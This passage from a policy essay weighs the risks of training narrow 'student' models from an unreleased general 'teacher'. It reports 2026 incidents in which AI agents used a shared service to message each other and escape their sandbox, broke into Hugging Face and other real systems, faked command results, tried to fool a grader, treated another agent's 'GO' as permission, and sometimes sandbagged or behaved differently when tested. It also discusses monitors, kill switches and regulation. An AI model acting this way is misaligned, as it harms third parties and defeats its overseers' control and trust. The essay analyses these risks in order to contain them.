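The next day OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case, which it later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hundreds of *agents*, copies of a model that use software tools, were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

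OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but gave them a shared service for installing software. The agents used this service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold solutions to the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found in the agents' transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat on the entire test. However, they had read the published paper about the test and feared that the automatic marker would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining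 the attack was to find out how the marker worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the marker never checked how an agent had got its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents saw only five customer datasets, all apparently related to cybersecurity tests. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company, and took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

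Some agents left the message board after deciding that the activity was unethical. Another recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation. A company that tells its models to act only with permission therefore also has to teach them who can give it.

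People had several chances to intervene. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff following up on a security alert found the same kind of activity but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

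OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Hamit (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had gained such access. The models were supposed to break into simulated networks and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that built the test environments, had left them connected to the internet.

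Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached credentials and a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers, and used what it gained to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the system as real. O'Neill and Ghaffary point out in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the intrusions. The earliest case dated from April.

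Anthropic called this closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' values, since it had given them false information. That is fair about the open connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised that its target was probably real and carried on. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. They took harmful actions much less often, but still at "concerning rates", and always after stating that the environment was simulated.

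### What confinement to factory work would have prevented

None of these incidents began with a customer's request, so a ban on external access would not have stopped them. A stricter rule would allow the general model to be used only for training narrow models. That might have prevented the GitHub post, since writing and labelling letters for a narrow model would not have required entering a contest.

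The other incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. A model factory needs this kind of test too, even though it will never sell the teacher. Without it, the company would not know what an insider or a thief could do with the teacher, or how strongly to guard it. The company would also want to test some students for hacking skills, such as the one that repairs a bank's software.

The tests could be much safer, however. OpenAI sensibly switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it also ran the tests without the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Leaving those monitors on would not have lowered the models' scores. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors, they raised an alarm at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models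 attempt unexpected actions during training*. That point was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The earliest signs of trouble appeared during ordinary office work. On 8 May, two months before the attack, OpenAI was training a model on a task that involved completing a spreadsheet. The task referred to several online files, but the agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible. Instead of stopping, the agent tried to break into the software-installation service. On 12 May, another agent needed a file it couldn't reach and started the message board by leaving a note asking other agents to upload it.

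The billing-code order could easily produce the same situation. If the specification refers to a code book that the hospital group forgot to attach, the teacher has an impossible task. Without tools, the teacher would be unlikely to cause much trouble. But the company has to train the teacher before using it, and developers now train general models on thousands of tasks that do involve tools. The teacher could therefore cause trouble during training, even if the company later uses it only for routine work.

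The share of incidents that confinement would prevent is hard to estimate because the public knows about only some of them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). According to IBTimes UK, the figure refers to cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, not to successful attacks, and OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of them. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the problem, and there is some support for this in The Decoder's report that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all of them. In Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, suspects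 that there are other incidents nobody has detected or disclosed.

### Misuse by insiders

None of the disclosures above involved a malicious employee, so concern about insiders rests on what they could do. Researchers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not learned to refuse harmful requests. Transformer notes that someone with access to such a version could have it organise a large cyberattack, or use a well-behaved model to pass its own weights to a foreign government.

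Keeping the model in-house reduces the number of people who could misuse it from millions of customers to perhaps a few hundred staff, but it gives each of those staff more power relative to everyone else. When a general model is on sale, a bank can use it to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does, and a government or a newspaper can get much the same help as the developer's executives. If only the developer has the model, nobody outside can defend themselves with anything as good. This is a serious objection to the proposal, and it gets stronger as the gap between the general model and the best public model widens.

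Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give staff different levels of access based on what their work requires, possibly with security clearance for the highest level. They also propose an internal board to oversee these decisions. These rules should work reasonably well against a junior engineer, but less well against a chief executive, who can usually change the rules and may choose the board.

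A model factory could make the junior engineer's job harder still. Most staff could submit a specification and receive a student, so only a small team would have direct access to the teacher. But an insider could place a false order. If an employee ordered a student that was good at finding software flaws, the file might be small enough for anyone to carry out of the building. At two bytes per parameter, a 66-million-parameter student takes up about 130 megabytes. The company would therefore have to vet orders from its own staff as carefully as orders from customers.

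### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the teacher's weights gets everything the company has withheld, and can use it to make as many students as they like. Transformer considers AI companies' security poor enough to make this a real risk. The July agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's research clusters is indirect evidence for that view, since a skilled human attacker might have managed it too. In response OpenAI tightened access to its weights and quarantined those of the research model.

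Keeping the general model in-house makes it easier to protect from theft. A model that serves millions of customers has to run on many machines, perhaps in several companies' data centres, whereas one used only to train narrow models could run in one well-guarded place. But a thief has more reason to steal a model that nobody can rent.

Using the general model only to produce training text for narrow models also makes theft of its weights easier to notice. The text for one billing-code order is about 16 megabytes when compressed, while Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. If the weights are three terabytes, a thief would have to move as much data as the text for more than 180,000 orders. The company could therefore physically limit how fast data leaves the general model's machines and still fill every order on time.

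This works only if the teacher sends out text rather than soft labels. Full soft labels for 15,000 letters come to 30 billion numbers, or about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 50 orders would contain as much data as the weights. To use soft labels, a company would have to train the students inside the guarded area and send out only the finished students.

### Corrupted students and research

A general model can do harm without leaving its sandbox if people rely on its work. Transformer describes how a capable model could sabotage research by altering a few figures, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards unproductive ideas. The model might do this because it had hostile aims, but according to Transformer, it would more likely be a side effect of trying too hard to follow instructions, for example by weakening oversight that might interrupt its task. Such sabotage would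 be hard to spot because nobody knows an experiment's correct result in advance.

When a company releases only narrow models trained from its general model, its internal research consists of producing those narrow models. The general model writes their training text, and it may also write the test questions and grade the answers. Through subliminal learning, the narrow models could pick up a hidden trait from training text that looks normal, and thousands of them could be on customers' own computers before anyone noticed.

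Stix and colleagues think that small specialised models seldom pose severe risks when a company uses them internally, except for *control monitors*, which watch other models for bad behaviour. Monitoring is a narrow task with a fixed set of answers, so a narrow model trained from the general model can do it well. However, that monitor might miss the general model's own misbehaviour. The company should train its monitors from a different model, even if they turn out slightly less accurate.

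No developer has yet reported a general model that sabotaged its students, but the July agents did try to tamper with evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined contained faked results of commands. The fakes were experiments and easy to notice. Agents also tried to edit the records of what they had done, but the investigators saw no case in which they changed the transcripts' original source. The agents were usually trying to fool the automatic marker and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is little reassurance for a model factory, which would use automatic marking for nearly everything. It should at least keep the clerks' own codes, and the program that compares them with the student's, on machines that the teacher can't reach.

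A company can also accidentally train unwanted behaviour into the general model it uses to train narrow ones. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. By July, OpenAI had unintentionally taught the model to look for shortcuts outside its task.

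### The developers' safeguards

OpenAI had accepted well before these incidents that a model can be dangerous before release. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the framework's highest risk level, "irrespective of deployment plans". By August 2026 the company was acting on this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it acknowledged that the risks of building and testing models internally grow with their abilities, and described a two-week pause in some of its training.

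OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out so that the company can find gaps in the isolation first. In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work. They can then let it use the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk, and relies more on the model's training and on real-time monitoring for attempts to bypass restrictions or leak data. It monitors every internal use that involves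 tools. In the external stage, when customers get the model, its training and the controls built into the product matter more than isolation.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But the training run continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were confused about whether it should have. In August the company had announced that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI may not have classed this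 alert as most severe, but the delay was about five times that limit. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

It has since built a central system called Control Room that can cut off any research job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job needs permission from Control Room before the model produces more output, so the cut-off doesn't depend on the job's own software. If Control Room fails, all the jobs stop. This is an improvement, but it only helps once somebody or something has decided to stop the job, and in September most of the delay came before that decision.

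Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes a problem with the tests that a model takes before each stage. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, possibly more often than researchers can detect. A model might do badly on purpose to face less monitoring later. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing them on transcripts of real internal work. It also intends to keep monitoring models in use, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on whether they noticed the test.

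In the July incidents, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did real damage partly because they believed they were in a test. The usual worry is that a model will behave well because it knows it is in one. Anthropic can make its tests more realistic, but a model that has seen many realistic tests may find it harder to tell when its actions have real consequences.

Nearly all of this information comes from the developers. METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their study, but their agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour during one week. The study did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs.

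### How much access the factory needs

Factory work needs much less access than general internal use. This table shows what the teacher would need for each part of the billing-code order:

| Job | Software tools | Internet | Memory of other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label real letters | None | None | None |
| Write new letters | None | None | None |
| Score the student's attempts | None | None | None |
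| Write and mark tests of the student | None for billing | None | Results from similar students would help |
| Design and run the training | Code and large computers | Perhaps software packages | Useful |

For the first four jobs, the teacher reads text and returns text or numbers. Engineers can supply the code book and the specification, and add new codes when the rules change. OpenAI already trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which suggests that a factory could operate without it too. Some orders require more than reading and returning text or numbers. Checking repairs for the bank's student, for example, requires running the repaired programs, but an ordinary script could do that on a separate machine and send the teacher the results.

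A teacher model that can only return text can't break into another company's servers, but it can still write bad training data. These limits therefore protect much more against unauthorised action than against corrupted student models. They also help against theft and insider misuse, for the reasons given above.

The company would have to enforce the limits strictly, because small exceptions can matter a great deal. OpenAI's agents had no permission to share a memory, but they all had access to the same software service and used it as a shared memory. In the factory, the obvious equivalent is the storage for finished letters. If one copy of the teacher can read what another has written there, the copies can exchange messages inside discharge letters. Each copy should be able to add letters to the storage but not read any, and should start each order with no memory of earlier ones, as Drexler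 recommended for his specialists.

The general model also needs a safe way to refuse a task. If a task requires a code book that is missing, for example, the model should be able to return the task as incomplete without losing reward. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. A company could add a simple check by including a few impossible tasks and watching what the general model does.

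Designing and running the training is the exception, since it requires code, computing power and perhaps the kind of software-installation service that failed in July. Engineers could do this themselves with fixed scripts, which should be practical for a thousand similar classifier orders but slower when each order needs a new method.

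## Whether a model factory needs a general agent

When each order needs a new method, the company could save its engineers a lot of time by letting the teacher manage the work. The teacher would read the hospital group's request, decide what data to write, start the training and fix whatever went wrong. That would make it an *agent* in the full sense, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses those steps itself. The factory needs a general model to write good discharge letters, but that doesn't mean the model has to manage the work too.

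### General ability as a collection of services

Four years after his report on distillation, Drexler described a future of *comprehensive AI services* in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or recognising speech. With enough services, people could get almost anything done, and if no service covered a task, other services would develop a new one. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, and no single system would need every ability or a lasting goal.

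The most important service in this picture is developing new services. Drexler divides it into smaller tasks, which include interpreting a request, asking for clarification, building and testing a system, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. These are close to the tasks a model factory would do. He assumes that AI will gradually automate all human work, including AI development, so he expects it to take over these tasks. Better tools would then help to build better tools, without any of them having to rewrite itself. Developers could test each finished product at length before anyone relied on it.

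Drexler uses translation to show that a system can have very broad knowledge and still be safe. A translator benefits from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. By contrast, a program that trades shares all day acts on its own and may know only about prices. Like the translator, a teacher model that labels discharge letters could know most of medicine and law and still do nothing between requests.

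But a general model can easily become an agent. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that GPT-3 could imitate agents although it had only learned to predict text. If engineers give such a model tools, a memory and an instruction to keep going, the same weights that answered single requests can pursue a goal. A company therefore has to control how people use the model as well as choose the right one.

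### One expensive model and many cheap ones

In 2023 Matthew Barnett objected that Drexler's account left out *foundation models*, large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler's report had given him the impression that companies would train a separate model from scratch for each task, which he thought would be extremely wasteful.

In a hypothetical example from Barnett, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion, so companies would automate slowly and start with the most profitable tasks. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Once somebody had paid for the general model, automation could spread very quickly.

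He expects only a few companies to be able to afford the general model. They would still make specialist models because small models are cheaper to run, but they would shrink a translation model much more than one that does a chief executive's job. Faults in the general model could spread to every model trained from it, although a small number of developers might be easier to control.

This describes a model factory better than Drexler's report does. However, the $999 billion buys knowledge and skill, and the company still decides how much authority to give the model that has them. Barnett's example works equally well whether the general model runs the factory or only answers the factory's requests.

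A commenter on Barnett's post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that copies of a model share the same values and memories, so a million copies are more like one agent than an economy of separate services. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that its copies did not plot together toward long-term goals. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a large scale in July 2026 once they had somewhere to leave messages, but some of them refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

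Drexler revisited his report in 2023 too. He had imagined specialised systems, but acknowledged that language models had shown how one technology could provide many services. He thought this partly supported his view, because a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable.

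In a later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler treats generality as a specialised job. A large model would interpret a request and keep track of the context, then delegate the detailed work to smaller models. Part of his argument is about cost. The computation needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on, D. The best D grows in proportion to N, so:

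> training cost ∝ N · D ∝ N²

By this rule, the budget for training one model with 500 billion parameters would be enough to train 100 models with 50 billion or 10,000 models with 5 billion. The 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters in total. A model factory would benefit less than these figures suggest, because it has to train the large teacher before it can train any students. Many of the small models would also use some of their parameters to store the same knowledge of English.

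Drexler also warns that the coordinating model could direct enormous AI resources while having very little ability of its own. A company that tested only what this model could do alone might badly underestimate it.

### Arguments for a unified agent

Richard Ngo, who had discussed comprehensive AI services with Drexler several times, doubted that such services could compete with a unified agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something good enough. He also argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. His example is writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

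He also worries about the service that combines the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out very long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them.

The billing-code order largely avoids Ngo's first problem because it divides cleanly into stages. One produces a specification, the next produces letters, and the later ones produce a trained model and test scores. An order for a student that contests insurance claims would be harder to divide. If the student failed its test, the cause could lie in the specification, the data or the choice of starting model, and someone would have to understand all three to find it.

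Gwern makes an economic argument for agents based on *Amdahl's law*, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster:

> speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the time taken by the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If an order takes ten days and people account for four of them, the factory could never become more than 2.5 times as fast, because even infinitely fast computers would leave those four days. As the computers improve, people account for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the company has more reason to remove them. Ngo makes a similar prediction about a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice.

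Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. In one toy problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs about log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, instead of about 1/ε. For an error rate of 1%, ignoring constants, that means about 7 examples instead of 100. In the billing-code order, the teacher could check which codes the student confuses and write more letters about those codes.

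However, an ordinary program can do much of this by counting the errors for each code and requesting more letters where the count is high. Many of Gwern's examples involve small choices, such as which part of an image a network examines most closely. They are good evidence that a system benefits from making choices within a task, but weaker evidence that it should have authority over the whole job. One example does come close to a factory run by its teacher. In it, a customer uploads examples and puts a price on errors, and a top-level network designs the model using what it has learned from thousands of earlier customers.

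### Three ways to fill the billing-code order

The company could have its staff direct every step, write fixed software that calls the teacher when needed, or hand the whole order to the teacher. The teacher's knowledge is the same in all three, but its powers are very different:

| | Staff-run factory | Scripted factory | Teacher-run factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | An engineer | Software that engineers have checked | The teacher |
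| Teacher's authority | Drafts and advises | Answers one bounded request at a time | Changes the plan and spends computing time |
| Teacher's memory | The current conversation | The current request | The whole order, and perhaps earlier ones |
| Teacher's tools | None | None, because the software runs any code | Code, training machines and messages to the customer |

Another commenter on Barnett's post recommends a design much like the scripted factory. Engineers would break the work into the smallest possible tasks and erase the model's input after each one. Carefully checked, human-written code would control the whole process. The commenter also wants models from different developers to check one another's work.

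**Specification.** The hospital group's request will probably have gaps, such as whether to code an old illness that didn't affect the patient's stay. In a staff-run factory, an engineer would ask the hospital group about these gaps, perhaps after the teacher pointed them out. In a scripted factory, the teacher would compare the request with a checklist and draft the questions, and the software would hold the order until somebody answered them.

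A teacher that handled the order would discuss gaps in the specification directly with the hospital group. This would be quick, but whoever sets the specification also decides what counts as success. If the teacher had difficulty with rare codes, it could persuade the hospital group to leave them out.

**Writing the data.** An engineer in a staff-run factory would ask for a batch of letters, read some of them and adjust the instructions. This works well at the start but is slow for producing 15,000 letters. The software in a scripted factory could send 15,000 separate requests, each with one set of diagnoses and the relevant pages of the code book. It could reject any letter with an invalid code, then request more on the subjects where the student did badly.

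The teacher-run factory has an advantage when the student's mistakes have an unexpected cause, such as an abbreviation that means one thing at one hospital and something else everywhere else. A program that counts errors would keep ordering more letters without identifying the cause. But the software could also send the teacher 50 of the mistakes and ask for a likely explanation, which an engineer could then check, so the teacher would help find the cause without controlling what the factory does next.

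**Training.** For a billing classifier, a script could try three starting models at four learning rates and keep the best of the 12 results. In 2019 Drexler counted automated searches like this as part of the automation of AI research, although people still had to decide what the search would cover. A teacher could go further and write and test a new training method. It would need to run code on large computers to do that, and OpenAI had a problem with this kind of access in 2026.

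**Testing.** If the teacher wrote both the letters and the answer key, the student could get full marks for repeating the teacher's mistakes. The staff-run and scripted factories can avoid this by scoring the student on letters that the hospital group's clerks have coded. A mostly teacher-run factory could also avoid it if the teacher controlled neither the final test nor the decision to deliver the student.

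**Maintenance.** Billing codes change, so the student will need retraining. In a staff-run factory, an engineer would reopen the order. Software could instead start retraining when a new code book arrived, then ask a person to approve the result. As the commenter also suggests, it could measure how much each incoming letter differed from the training letters and send unusual ones to a clerk.

Maintenance would change the teacher's position more than any other stage. A billing-code order normally ends when the hospital group receives its student. If the teacher also had to maintain that student and thousands of others for years, it would need a long memory and regular contact with customers, and its job would never end. It would then closely resemble the overseer that worried Ngo.

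### How strong the pull is

Scripts take time to write, so the economics depend on how many similar orders the company receives. Suppose that staff spend four days on each order when they run it by hand. Writing and checking a script takes them 30 days, after which each order needs half a day for approvals. A teacher-run order also needs half a day of supervision, but no script. With these invented figures, the staff time per order would be:

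| Number of similar orders | Staff-run | Scripted | Teacher-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days | 30.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 10 | 4 days | 3.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 0.53 days | 0.5 days |

Letting the teacher run the factory would save almost nothing over a script for a thousand billing classifiers, but it would save several days over running the factory by hand for a single unusual order. The table also overstates the benefit of the teacher-run factory, because it leaves out the work of guarding an agent with access to code and training machines.

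A company could reduce the cost of unusual orders by having the teacher write a new script, which engineers would check before the software ran it. This applies Drexler's separation of development from use to the factory, since the teacher helps design the process but doesn't control it afterwards. Checking the scripts would still take human work, though. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

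An index Anthropic published in September 2026 gives some evidence of how quickly companies hand over this kind of work. It measures how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

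Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

The scale measures how much of the work AI does, not how much authority it has. A teacher-run order with a human supervisor would count as AL4, but a scripted factory could also fill routine orders with hardly any human effort, even though the teacher never chose the next step. The index therefore may not show a rapid move towards teacher-run factories, even though it appears to. Anthropic also based the index on its own records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

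METR (2026), an independent organisation, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which tried to measure the same trend with a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. The September index avoids some of these problems by using work records. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. That criticism is still relevant, so the absence of AL5 work is only mildly reassuring.

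OpenAI made a similar announcement in early September, which Ghaffary mentions briefly in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In its post, "Research acceleration", OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI also said in the post that it had paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face.

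The billing-code order is a well-defined task that might take a few days, so a leading developer could probably let its teacher run one now, with an engineer available to help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published result from the original code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. This is relevant because a routine order mostly involves repeating a known method. But Anthropic also says that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development itself. Its own figures and OpenAI's come from companies that benefit when their models look capable.

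The September figures also suggest how a large teacher-run factory would be supervised. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 during August. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. In a factory with thousands of teacher-run orders in progress, human supervisors would see very few of the teacher's decisions.

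### When the factory has an agent at its centre

The factory has a unified agent at its centre if the teacher carries memories and goals from one order to the next and can decide how to use the company's resources to pursue those goals. Splitting the teacher's work into thousands of short sessions makes little difference if each session can read the notes left by earlier ones and continue the same plan.

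A company could reach this point without deciding to, through a series of changes that would each save some work. It might give the teacher a record of past orders so that the teacher stops repeating mistakes, then let it choose which order to fill next, and finally give it a target such as keeping customers satisfied. Ngo expects a similar process in companies generally, ending with a system that has an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value.

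The factory has no such agent if people or fixed software choose the steps, each copy of the teacher starts afresh, and someone other than the teacher decides whether the student has passed. This is true even if the teacher knows more than everyone on the staff. As a middle course, the company could let the teacher run one unusual order with a fixed budget and deadline, then remove its memory and its access to tools. The company would have an agent for a few days, with all the risks of giving it those tools, but the agent would have much less opportunity to pursue a plan across many orders.

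The company loses little by doing without an agent when it trains students to handle billing codes, invoices and customer complaints. It would have more difficulty with the bank's software-repair model or a student that contests insurance claims, because finding out why such a student fails requires looking at the whole order and perhaps developing a new training method. If the company ruled out even a temporary agent, it would have to fill those orders slowly by hand or turn them down.

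## Outside oversight of a model that is never released

A company can promise to give its teacher no internet access and no memory between orders, but outsiders can't easily check that it keeps the promise. If the company sold the teacher, outsiders would at least learn what the model could do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the sources of information that come with a public release: users report problems, researchers and journalists investigate, and competitors look for weaknesses. A model used only in-house provides none of this information, so outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them.

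Even rivals can test a public model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Outsiders could test the teacher only if its developer invited them.

Outsiders would use and study the students, which would replace some of this scrutiny. The hospital group will complain if the codes are wrong, and researchers who have a student's weights can examine it more closely than a model behind an online service. They might find an odd trait that the student picked up from its teacher. But tests of a billing student can't show whether its teacher can break into a network, which is the kind of thing a government would want to know.

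The public would also lose track of how fast AI is improving. In a late 2026 study, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index of capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The study traced the acceleration to unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could believe the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. If Anthropic had sold only narrow students, outsiders would not have had even the public models' scores.

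### What the laws cover

Laws on advanced AI usually identify a powerful model by the computation used to train it, measured in *FLOP* (single arithmetic operations). Many of the duties then begin when the developer releases the model. The table applies four sets of rules to a company that keeps its teacher in-house and sells small students:

| Rules | Teacher used only in-house | Small student | Status in December 2026 |
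|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably covered if used in the EU | Far below the threshold for the strictest duties | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Covered by confidential reports, but not by public ones | Below the threshold | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Below the threshold | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
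| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Must supply information on request, but the main penalty doesn't reach it | Probably not covered | A bill, introduced in September 2025 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has to notify the authorities, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. These duties apply when the developer places the model on the EU market, so a company that sells only narrow models trained from a general one might argue that it has never placed the general model on the market.

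Recital 97 of the Act makes this argument difficult. If a developer builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market, and "putting into service" includes a company's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most general models in regular internal use. The recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. That exemption is unlikely to help a company that needs its general model to make the narrow models it releases. However, recitals only guide interpretation, and this reading is untested. A company that used its general model only outside the EU, and released only narrow models inside it, would have a better case.

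The Code of Practice sets out how to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed reports on a model's capabilities are due when it goes on the market. For an internal model, regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

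Under the EU Act, the teacher's computation counts towards the student's total, because Recital 111 includes computation used to generate synthetic data. This adds little to a billing student's total. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token, so a teacher with a trillion parameters would use about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write and code 15,000 letters. Training a 500-million-parameter base model on a trillion tokens would add about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or only 0.03% of the threshold. A large base model shared by many students could get much closer to the threshold. Running the same teacher over 700 billion tokens to produce soft labels would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 14% of the threshold, before counting the base model's own training.

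California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are nearly identical, and both explicitly cover internal use. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send regulators a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if somebody's life is in immediate danger.

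The public learns much less. A developer must publish a report on a model only if it deploys that model, and both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company that sold only students would therefore never have to publish such a report on its teacher. The students wouldn't require one either, because they are too small.

The revenue test also lets some companies avoid reporting, even though low sales of the student models don't make the teacher any less dangerous. A company funded mostly by investors that sold $400 million worth of student models a year would not have to send the quarterly summaries, while a competitor with an identical teacher and higher sales would.

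The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A student model trained for billing would cost far too little to qualify even under that clause. The clause would have been more relevant to a large shared base model, or to a small general model that a company presented as narrow.

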